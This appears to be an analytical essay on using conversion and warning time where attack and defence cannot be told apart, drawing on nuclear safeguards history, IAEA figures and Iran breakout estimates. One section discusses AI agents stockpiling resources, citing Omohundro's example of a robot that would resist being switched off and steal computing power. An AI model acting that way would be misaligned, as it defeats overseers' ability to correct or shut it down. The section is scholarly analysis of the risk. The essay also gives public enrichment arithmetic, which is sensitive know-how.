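# Conversion time as a substitute for telling attack from defence in chips, power and factories

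## Why a chip or a factory does not show whether its owner means to attack

Conversion time is how long it takes, once repurposing starts, to turn a general-purpose resource into a usable offensive capability, meaning the ability to carry out a specified attack. General-purpose resources, such as computer chips, electricity and factories, have both peaceful and hostile uses. A country that buys hundreds of thousands of chips may want to design medicines, sell software, guard its own networks or break into a neighbour's, and the purchases look much the same in every case. Nuclear inspectors met this problem early, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Part of the response was to ask how long the switch would take, and whether outsiders would notice in time to act.

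Whether the same question helps with chips, power and factories depends on what goes wrong when rivals cannot infer each other's intentions from what they buy. International relations scholars have studied this problem for decades.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, what one party does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this to the lack of an authority above states that could enforce their promises. Each state must protect itself, and many means of protection can also do harm. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. British ministers correctly saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but tended to overlook the threat their own ships posed to German trade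 and colonies. Good intentions would not have solved this, because a government content with what it has cannot bind its successors.

Jervis used two variables to explain why the dilemma is much worse in some periods than in others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than holding one's own. This balance affects whether a dollar of defence offsets more or less than a dollar of attack in an arms race, and whether the side that strikes first in a crisis gains by it. The second variable is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell equipment for attack from equipment for defence or civilian use. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

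| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders expected war to be short and whoever moved first to win. But trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if governments had understood their own technology, they would have been in the doubly stable world instead.

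Of the two variables, distinguishability matters more. An advantage for the defence only softens the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive equipment nearly abolishes it, because a state can then buy protection without threatening anyone. Peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, and they have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on offensive weapons. They also get time to respond, because an aggressor has to develop and deploy offensive weapons before using them. If it cannot disguise the purchase and the purchase takes a while, the others can keep modest forces until they see it arming.

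Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Some cases support him. Anti-aircraft missiles seem as defensive as a weapon can be, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Germany fortified its western border in the 1930s partly so that France could not interfere while it put pressure on Central Europe. A peaceful state may also want offensive arms, to retake lost ground or to help an ally. Jervis accepted all this but still held that plenty of equipment is clearly offensive or clearly defensive. He counted a thing as defensive if it could keep an enemy out but could not enter the enemy's territory, as is true of a fort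 or a fixed gun.

The test works for a fort because a fort has one physical function and stays in place. There is no obvious equivalent for a warehouse of chips, which can support an attack on the other side of the world without being moved.

### What a purchase tells an observer

Jervis noted that states were more alarmed by a rival's new transport facilities when these had no commercial value, since only a military motive could then explain them. This remark fits general-purpose resources better than anything he wrote about weapons. Commercial value obscures the owner's motive, even when the owner does not intend it to.

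Under Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a rival make a purchase should multiply the earlier odds that the rival plans an attack by the ratio of the probability that an attacker would make the purchase to the probability that a peaceful state would. Suppose the observer starts with a suspicion of 10%, and that nine in ten attackers but only one in ten peaceful states would build a certain railway to an empty frontier. The ratio is 9, and seeing the railway raises the suspicion to 50%. If the rival instead builds a large data centre, which nine in ten attackers and eight in ten peaceful states would build, the ratio is 1.125 and the suspicion rises to only about 11%. These figures are invented, but any purchase that peaceful states are almost as likely to make as attackers is weak evidence of a plan to attack.

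The same reasoning applies to the industry that produces weapons, where it is called dual-use distinguishability. In the nuclear case, a new production technology matters in this analysis only if it makes a bomb easier, faster or more secret to build. The danger then depends on whether it also makes an energy programme harder to tell apart from a weapons programme. If the two become impossible to tell apart, honest states can reassure others only by giving up the technology. If telling them apart becomes harder but still possible, states can hide some weapons programmes, and peaceful energy programmes come under suspicion.

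Industrial 3D printing could make it either harder or easier to tell what a factory produces. A conventional workshop has moulds and special tools that give some indication of its product, and a hall of printers has few of these. But printers work from digital files and can log what they make, so an owner who wanted to prove peaceful use might have better records to show than a conventional workshop would. How easily outsiders can tell what a factory produces depends partly on choices its builders make.

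### Two dimensions, and what they mean for treaties

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) made the idea specific enough to score individual technologies. They define distinguishability as how easily military use can be told from civilian use, and judge it on four attributes: the technology's physical properties, how its makers develop it, how its users deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a military asset. They also consider integration, which is how widely and cheaply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

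When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch a state breaking an arms control treaty, and when the technology is everywhere, looking closely exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. A state can accept either problem alone. Military and civilian nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated, so governments accepted inspectors in their reactors, who learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Ships are everywhere, but heavy guns and armour are hard to miss, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 managed without inspectors. Technologies with both problems fall into what the two authors call a dead zone.

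Their evidence covers twenty-four weapons technologies, some split by period, which makes twenty-nine cases. Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biological weapons got a treaty, and it has serious verification problems. Only two cases are at the favourable end, where a technology is both distinctive and isolated, and both came from the space race, so the scoring alone would be weak evidence.

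The more persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964, when space rockets and missiles still shared boosters and launch sites, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos while space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the limits of the SALT agreements followed. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. Early ones were few and specialised, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. Worsening relations are the rival explanation for that failure,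 but the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first round was making no progress.

### Where chips, electricity and factories fall

Vaynman and Volpe left chips, power and factories out of their data because they are not weapons. They did give a quick coding of such technologies in an appendix, where semiconductors, electricity, industrial manufacturing and high-performance computers all score low on distinguishability and high on integration, which puts them in the dead zone. They warn against reading much into the absence of treaties on these technologies, since states never stood to gain much from limiting them. The case for placing them in the dead zone therefore rests on the two attributes themselves.

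An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or a TPU (Google's tensor processing unit). Companies use accelerators for training, which makes or improves an AI model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. The same hardware can serve a model that plans deliveries or one that looks for weaknesses in a power grid. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the large clusters of chips used to train the most advanced models are industrial installations with heavy demands for power, cooling and networking. Outsiders can therefore find a cluster, but they cannot tell what work it does, since one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To find out, an inspector might need the chip inventory, the network traffic and details of the training job, which would also reveal how fast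 the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks lie.

Electricity is the extreme case of fungibility, which is how easily a resource moves from one use to another without loss. The same current can run an arms plant or a hospital, and a meter shows only how much power a site draws and when. Electricity is also about as integrated with the rest of a country's activity as a resource can be, so an inspector with full access to the grid would learn something about nearly everything in the country.

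Factories are less fungible, because machines suit some products better than others, but inspectors in Germany after the First World War still struggled to separate military from civilian machinery. The Treaty of Versailles limited German arms production, and Allied inspectors had some 7,000 factories to deal with. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the inspectors were told to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery made specially for war, such as lathes for gun barrels. Many machines could serve both purposes. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Much of the machine-tool industry survived, and the inspectors had to keep returning unannounced to check that no one had secretly converted a plant. Even with powers that no state would grant a rival today, they could not tell from the machines alone whether a plant would be used to make arms.

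The scoring leaves out a further difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether a use is military or civilian, while Jervis asked whether a military posture serves attack or defence. A rival needs both answers, and for AI the second is no easier to get than the first. A defence ministry that uses its chips to look for software flaws runs the same search whether it intends to repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI systems as generally neutral between the two. For example, pattern-recognition methods can flag an intrusion or help design one that escapes notice. They also think attack is often easier, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding all of them, though they expect the balance to vary from field to field. Where attack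 is easier, these resources belong in the doubly dangerous corner of the table.

### Owners that are not states

The owner of a stockpile could also be an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world. A security dilemma can arise between any parties that cannot hold each other to promises and cannot see each other's intentions, and AI agents might meet both conditions.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal need not be harmless. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its chess, and to steal it if nothing in its goal counts against stealing. The argument generalises because space, time, matter and usable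 energy help with almost any goal. By Bayes' rule, if almost every goal leads to stockpiling, an observer who sees a stockpile learns almost nothing about its owner's goal.

The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that a wide range of ends share the same means. If so, an agent with limited goals might not stop gathering resources early enough to stand out. An agent that cared only about one small region could still gather resources far beyond it, to fortify the region and double-check its own work, as long as gathering them took little effort. This agent resembles Jervis's peaceful state. It wants to keep what it has and fears robbery, but to an outside observer its reserves of chips and power look like an attacker's.

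In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Nick Bostrom's version of the thesis, working out what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow finds that such an agent would have some biases, including one towards preserving its own desires, but that the odds of it seeking resources are no better than even. One objection is that the thesis concerns actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, and Gallow's models contain little like them. If Gallow is still right, a stockpile would reveal more about an agent than Omohundro's argument allows, because it would show that the agent is one of those that want resources. It would not show whether the agent wants them for attack or for defence.

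Little work addresses this last question directly. Omohundro discusses what agents will want, but not what rivals could infer from their holdings. Corsi and colleagues deliberately exclude contests between two parties and treat society as a whole as the party at risk. Daley writes about the United States and China. The argument that agents with limited goals would face a security dilemma over compute and power is an inference from two largely separate bodies of work, and it is weakest where there are rivals. Grabbing resources carries little risk for an agent with no competitors, but among equals it may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, and an agent that foresaw this might hold back.

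### Time in place of appearance

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour rather than possession. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. Daley looks for an earlier safeguard, an agreement that gives each side advance warning of the other's large training runs. This is weaker than a cap on AI capability, but it could keep both sides from being surprised, provided neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

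Jervis's peaceful states also got warning from weapons they could recognise, provided that the aggressor's preparations were slow and hard to hide. Rivals can recognise a tank as an offensive weapon when a state buys it. They learn next to nothing about a state's intentions when it buys chips, power or factories, but the state may still have slow work to do that is hard to hide before it can use them to attack, such as refitting machines, training models, and building and testing equipment. A rival who cannot find out what a resource is for might still know that it cannot become dangerous in less than, say, eight months, and that some of the work would be visible well before then. The idea to be tested is whether such a delay can substitute for the ability to tell attack from defence, which states have with forts and tanks.

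## Calculating whether a warning comes in time

Suppose a rival would need eight months to turn its chips or factories into a means of attack. Whether that delay protects others depends on how soon they learn that the conversion has begun and how long they need to respond. Nuclear policy has a simple formula for this, which Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Senator John Glenn, set out in the 1980s during a dispute over plutonium. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported his analysis in a legal opinion, *B-219816* (1988).

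Weiss defined four intervals that follow a diversion, which is when a country takes nuclear material out of peaceful use. Conversion time is how long the country then needs to make the material into an explosive device. Detection time is how long others take to discover the diversion. Warning time is the conversion time that remains once they discover it. Reaction time is how long they need to put together a diplomatic response that stops the country from finishing the device.

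Warning time = conversion time − detection time

Warning is timely if warning time > reaction time

If the rival needs eight months to convert and others take two months to notice, the others have six months' warning. That is enough for a response that takes five months but not for one that takes seven. A negative warning time means the rival finishes before anyone finds out.

A warning comes in time only if conversion time is longer than detection time and reaction time combined. Better inspection shortens detection time, but even instant detection gives a warning no longer than the conversion itself. If conversion takes eight months and a response takes ten, better inspection alone cannot give enough warning. Others would have to slow the conversion, respond faster, or learn of the plan before the work starts.

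### From Wohlstetter's argument to the 1978 Act

The concern behind the formula is older than Weiss's analysis. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter described it in a 1976 essay, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprint in *Nuclear Heuristics*. He argued that within about ten years many countries, including some that had promised not to make a bomb, could come within hours of having one without plainly breaking any agreement. Inspectors check whether a state has diverted material. A state that lawfully separates plutonium from used reactor fuel and stores it under inspection has diverted nothing, so inspectors have nothing to report until the state takes the last short step to a bomb.

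Wohlstetter compared such a state with the United States in the spring of 1947. The United States was then the world's only nuclear power, but its bombs were stored in pieces in crates. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the country had no skilled teams. Under the export rules of 1976, a state without nuclear weapons could lawfully get closer to a usable bomb than the United States was in 1947.

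He concluded that other governments had to detect the approach to a bomb while they could still do something about it, and that catching a violation was not enough. Even careful accounting could not give them that warning if the material was only days or weeks from use in a weapon, so the rules had to limit what states could hold. American policy was inconsistent on this point. The United States refused to sell plants that could produce highly enriched uranium, which is usable in weapons, yet it had shipped about five tons of the uranium itself to other countries.

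The first American plan for international control, in 1946, was expected to give far more time. An international authority would have owned all the dangerous plants, and the planners expected two to three years' warning if a state turned to making weapons. But their estimate relied on the mistaken belief that plutonium could be made unusable in bombs. Wohlstetter found officials and industry spokesmen still repeating versions of that belief thirty years later. An estimate of conversion time can be wrong because the technical beliefs behind it are wrong, and people can go on trusting it after those beliefs have been disproved.

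Wohlstetter was also careful about what a short conversion time proves. Only three more countries tested a device in the 22 years after Britain's first test, though one well-known study from around 1960 had suggested that there might be ten new nuclear powers within five years. He thought such forecasts had failed because they were based on which countries could build a bomb and left out their reasons for wanting one or not. He worried that a state could build up material for civilian reasons and put off deciding whether to make a bomb until only a short step remained. Chips and factories raise this problem in a purer form, since no treaty limits how many a state may own.

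Two years after the essay, Congress wrote warning time into law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 requires other countries to get American consent before they reprocess used fuel (chemically separate the plutonium from it) if the fuel came from the United States or passed through an American-supplied reactor. Transferring more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons also requires consent. The government may consent only if this will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In judging that risk, it must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the state could make an explosive device. Glenn, who managed the bill in the Senate, told his colleagues that no part of the bill was more important than this requirement.

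The first House version was stricter. It made timely warning a condition of approval, and the House committee thought ordinary reprocessing could not meet it, because reprocessing would give at most a few days or weeks of warning. The committee wanted about as much warning as used fuel would give in verified storage in a country with no reprocessing plant. It also told officials to assume that the state had already done its weapons research and lacked only the material.

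The executive branch objected that such a rule could exclude every form of reprocessing and would prejudge an international study then under way. The compromise listed several factors and gave the most weight to timely warning. The Senate committees accepted that the government might sometimes approve a request without timely warning if a strong combination of other factors compensated. These factors included the country's commitment to nonproliferation, its ties to the United States and the stability of its government.

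### A technical estimate or a political judgment

The first approvals under the new standard came in the mid-1980s. Switzerland and Japan had sent used fuel of American origin to France for reprocessing, and both wanted to use the plutonium experimentally in reactors. The Department of Energy approved the transfers and sent Congress two reports with nearly identical wording. In both, the department called timely warning the foremost factor. About the plutonium itself, it stated only its belief that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, was applying effective safeguards where the material was going. It did not estimate how long Switzerland or Japan would need to make a weapon.

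Glenn complained, and Weiss agreed, that the government had used political grounds unrelated to the two countries' technical capabilities to decide that the test was met. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, accepted that the transfers were not a significant risk. But it too considered timely warning an essentially technical matter, and thought politics belonged in the overall judgment of risk. The executive branch maintained that political factors could also count towards timely warning.

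GAO used Weiss's intervals to find out where the two sides differed. Everyone agreed that reaction time depends on politics, and that conversion time is a technical matter that depends on the material, plants and skilled people a country has, so the dispute was about detection time. The executive branch argued that with some countries, particularly those that posed no inherent risk of proliferation, American intelligence would learn of a planned diversion before it happened.

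Warning time can be much longer if the warning comes before the diversion. If a country needs ten days to convert its material, an inspector who notices the diversion at once gives ten days' warning, while an informant who reveals the plan sixty days before the diversion gives seventy. Weiss's definition allowed for such cases, since it included predicting a diversion through intelligence.

GAO accepted the executive branch's reading as legally permissible. It noted that Congress had removed the words "reliable detection" from the bill, and with them the assumption that others would learn of a diversion only afterwards. But in GAO's view, political factors could count only to the extent that they changed the time between the first indication of a diversion and a finished device, and they could not replace the technical estimate. The two reports to Congress contained no such estimate, and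 GAO found that they fell short of what Congress had intended. The department gave a fuller analysis in its next report, on reprocessing at the Japanese plant at Tokai-Mura.

GAO's distinction is sound but easy to forget in practice. A long alliance makes a diversion less likely, but it does not by itself mean that Washington would learn of one sooner, and only the timing of the warning belongs in the formula. An official who counts friendship as warning is guessing at intentions again, which the calculation was supposed to make unnecessary. Greenberg (2019) makes a legal version of this objection in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*. If timely warning reflected the same political factors as the general judgment of risk, Congress would have had no reason to name it separately.

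The standard lost most of its practical force soon afterwards. The Reagan administration had begun to give consent years in advance instead of case by case. An agreement it sent to Congress in late 1987 allowed Japan to reprocess American-origin fuel for thirty years, partly in plants that did not yet exist. In a further opinion, GAO doubted that anyone could be confident about Japan's technical abilities, conversion times and relations with Washington over such a long period. The Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution against the agreement by 53 votes to 30. In the mid-1990s a similar agreement gave the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear community, consent for thirty years at any plant they chose. Greenberg, who thinks the policy mistaken, describes this as a systematic dismantling of the 1978 restrictions. GAO's doubt applies to any long agreement that depends on a conversion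 time, because that time can change while the agreement is in force.

### The inspectors' figures

The IAEA gives its own conversion times in the current edition of its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). There are four ranges, depending on the form in which a state holds the material. They are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the state has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes and has already made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They end when the metal components are ready, so they exclude transport and final assembly.

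The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary adds detection goals, which determine how often inspectors visit. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that a group of technical advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning. The last column of the table applies Weiss's formula to the two sets of figures, assuming that detection takes as long as the goal allows and that a month has thirty days.

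| Material the state starts with | Conversion time | Detection goal | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | −23 to −20 days |
| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | −23 to −9 days |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | −2 to 0 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year | −9 to 0 months |

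If a state holds metal and needs ten days to convert it, and inspectors take thirty days to notice, the warning time is 10 − 30 = −20 days. The components are ready 20 days before the inspectors raise the alarm. There is no warning in any row of the table, even at the slow end of its range.

The goals are upper limits, so detection could come sooner. If a state diverted metal at a random moment between monthly visits, and the next visit always revealed it, detection would take fifteen days on average. The warning time would still be negative, at −8 to −5 days. For uranium below 20%, with yearly visits, the average warning time would be between −3 and +6 months. But a state that planned to cheat would act just after the inspectors had left, rather than at a random moment.

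The shortfall follows from how the IAEA designed the system. According to the 2001 edition, detection time should roughly match conversion time. When the two are equal, the formula gives a warning time of zero, whatever their length. Greenberg explains that the IAEA aims for timely detection, which means discovering a diversion within the conversion time, while the standard in American law is timely warning, which means discovering it well before the conversion is complete. The one-month goal is too long even for timely detection in the first two rows. The Department of Energy therefore could not answer the question in the 1978 Act by pointing to IAEA safeguards, and it conceded in its own reports that timely warning was not an IAEA concept.

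The IAEA has changed its definition of detection time. In 2001 it was the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. In the 2022 edition it is the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, for example from the diversion to the end of the path, which makes it a deadline. Weiss's formula needs the time that detection actually takes, and anyone who uses the deadline instead will get a warning time of zero, however good the inspectors are.

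The 2001 edition allowed longer detection goals for states in which the IAEA had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. This has a technical basis, though it may look like the political leniency that Glenn objected to. The short conversion times are based on the assumption that the state has a hidden plant ready to run. Without one, the state must first build one or misuse a plant that inspectors already visit, which takes longer or is easier to notice.

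Actual detection times are harder to find out. Cochran wrote in 2005 that tight budgets and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reported that the IAEA's guidelines still set minimum timeliness goals but that its yearly safeguards report no longer showed the results. An outsider can therefore look up the conversion time and the goal, but not how often inspectors meet the goal.

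### Cochran's criticism and the reply from deterrence

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the IAEA's estimate for metal was reasonable. He estimated that the United States had completed the same step in nine days or less in 1945. But he was puzzled that the detection goal was about three times as long as the conversion it was meant to catch. He wanted the IAEA to set each goal at the short end of the conversion time range.

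Even this would not have satisfied him, because he considered the conversion times too short for diplomacy. A state that already had the material as metal could finish a bomb before the IAEA's staff could write a report for its governing board, let alone before the board could take the matter to the UN Security Council. He also doubted that meeting the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium would give timely warning. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and should not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel even on a small scale. Like Wohlstetter, he called for limits on what states may possess, because more frequent inspections could not lengthen the conversion times.

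The strength of the criticism depends on reaction time, for which neither GAO nor the IAEA gives a figure. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, reviews the case of Iran, which offers some evidence. In June 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare imported uranium and the places where it stored and processed the material. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. The Security Council passed its first two resolutions in 2006, three years after the report, and the negotiated limits on Iran's programme came in 2015, twelve years after the report.

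This is a poor measure of how fast governments can act in an emergency. They had less reason to hurry because nobody had caught Iran diverting a bomb's worth of material, and a military response could be much quicker than a diplomatic one. But even if an effective response takes only six months, uranium below 20% is the only one of the four kinds of material in the table that could meet the test. It would do so only if conversion took close to a year and detection took less than half that time.

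Defenders of inspection can reply that it can deter a state even if it doesn't give governments time to step in. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has two objectives, timely detection of a diversion and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A state that expects others to find out may also expect sanctions, isolation or an attack, and so may never attempt a diversion. The IAEA expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect, though it calls the effect essentially impossible to quantify.

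A simple model with invented values shows why late detection deters less. Suppose a state values a bomb at 100, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a diversion, the figure the IAEA used in 2001 for a high probability of detection. If governments can still stop the work when they learn of it, the state has a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of gaining nothing and paying a penalty. It should then expect a net loss if the penalty is more than about 11. If the warning comes too late, the state gets its bomb whether or not it is caught, and the penalty has to exceed about 111 for the state to expect a loss.

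Deterrence can therefore work without timely warning, but in this example it requires a penalty ten times as heavy. Governments may also find it harder to penalize a state that already has the bomb. Timing matters much less when detection is unlikely. At a detection probability of 20%, the IAEA's figure for a low probability, the penalty thresholds are 400 with timely warning and 500 without it.

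The reply answers part of Cochran's criticism. Inspection can deter a state even when the warning time is negative, provided that detection is likely and the penalties are severe and credible. Larrimore still thinks that the main goal of inspection should be early warning, so that governments have time to act. Deterrence also requires that the state have something it wants to hide. It therefore doesn't restrain Wohlstetter's state, which builds up its material lawfully and in full view of the inspectors, or a state that openly leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in January 2003. When a state leaves openly, detection takes no time, so the warning time equals the conversion time, which is seven to ten days if the state already holds the metal.

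## Choosing the starting point and the end point of the estimate

A conversion time is meaningful only if its start and end points are specified. The figure of seven to ten days would be longer if the estimate started with used reactor fuel instead of metal, or if it ended when a missile could carry the bomb. Breakout time, the usual figure for nuclear programmes, is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, but news reports have repeatedly presented it as the time needed to make the bomb itself.

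### How analysts calculate breakout time

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactor fuel typically contains less than 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. The time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb depends on how much uranium the state has in stock, how enriched it already is, and how fast the plant can enrich it further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains.

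Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of f, p and t. The work is then

P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The breakout time in years is the work divided by the number of units the plant can do in a year. Cochran calculated the uranium and work in the first three rows below, which are the amounts needed to produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93.5%. The last row applies the same formula to uranium already enriched to 60%. The times are for a small plant that can do 5,000 units a year and leave out any delay in rearranging the centrifuges.

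| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Uranium needed | Work (units) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 0.25% | 5,057 kg | 5,422 | 13 months |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 0.25% | 622 kg | 1,769 | 4 months |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 2% | 1,144 kg | 894 | 2 months |
| Enriched uranium, 60% | 20% | 46 kg | 72 | 5 days |

About two thirds of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%, and about 99% by the time it reaches 60%. A state that builds up a stock at 60% has therefore done nearly all the enrichment before the estimated conversion time begins. A large stock can also make up for a shortage of centrifuges. In the two rows for reactor fuel, the plant that leaves more uranium-235 in its waste finishes in half the time but uses nearly twice as much uranium.

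The result also depends on how much material counts as enough. The IAEA sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which allows for losses in manufacture. Cochran's organisation estimated that a state with little technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb with 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that a highly skilled state could do so with 5. With 16 kilograms as the threshold, every time in the table is about a third shorter.

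### The estimates for Iran

In April 2015 the White House said that Iran was two to three months from having enough material for a bomb. The nuclear deal signed that July limited Iran's centrifuges and capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. Under those limits, for at least ten years, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb at its declared plants. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council at the time, later said the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response", as quoted in the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service report. The negotiators had used Weiss's formula in reverse, starting from the reaction time and working back to the conversion time they needed.

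The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By March 2022 an American official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) estimated that the plant at Fordow, starting with about 275 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, could produce its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in less than a week and 174 kilograms in three weeks. State Department officials said that going back to the deal would not have restored the full year, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. The engineers would have kept that experience even if Iran had dismantled the machines.

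Estimates of the time to a finished bomb moved much less. When the negotiations ended, American intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for weaponization, which covers everything except producing the material. An official gave the same figure in April 2022. The analysts assumed Iran could produce the material and work on weaponization in parallel, so the total was roughly the longer of the two times.

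| Period | Enough material for one bomb | Finished bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015, before the deal | 2–3 months | about 1 year |
| Under the limits of the deal | at least 1 year | about 1 year |
| Spring 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year |
| Shortly before the June 2025 strikes | probably less than 1 week | 3–6 months |
| After the strikes | no route at the bombed plants | 9–12 months |

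On these figures, the deal lengthened the part of the work that inspectors could watch but not the total time to a bomb, because weaponization already took a year. When that part of the work later shrank to a week, the estimated time to a bomb was still about a year, but Iran could have spent most of that year in workshops that inspectors did not visit.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. According to a think-tank assessment reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Breakout time in the usual sense, which assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, could no longer be calculated. American intelligence agencies still had an estimate of the time Iran would need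 to build a complete bomb. People familiar with the assessments said that the strikes had lengthened it from between three and six months to between nine months and a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Two months of renewed war from February 2026 did not change that estimate.

Since then the starting point has become uncertain too. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (Grossi, 2025). They stopped their work again after 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). Since then the only important site they have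 visited is the Bushehr power station, in September. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material.

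IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such uranium, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By November 2026, inspectors had not checked this stock for about seventeen months. If Iran had secretly started building a bomb right after the strikes and needed nine to twelve months, it would have finished five to eight months before the November report. Nothing public suggests it did, and American and Iranian officials both say Iran has not resumed enrichment. But any warning would have had to come from intelligence services rather than inspectors.

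### Counting the material or the bomb

In September 2023, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported an estimate that Iran could produce enough fuel for a weapon in twelve days. Its first sentence describes the estimate correctly, but its headline presents it as the time to a weapon. Israel National News' *US report* made the reverse mistake in May 2026, when it called the nine to twelve months needed for a whole bomb Iran's "breakout time". Breakout took under a week before the strikes, so this label would make the programme appear to have slowed far more than it had. Before the strikes, a whole bomb would have taken three to six months.

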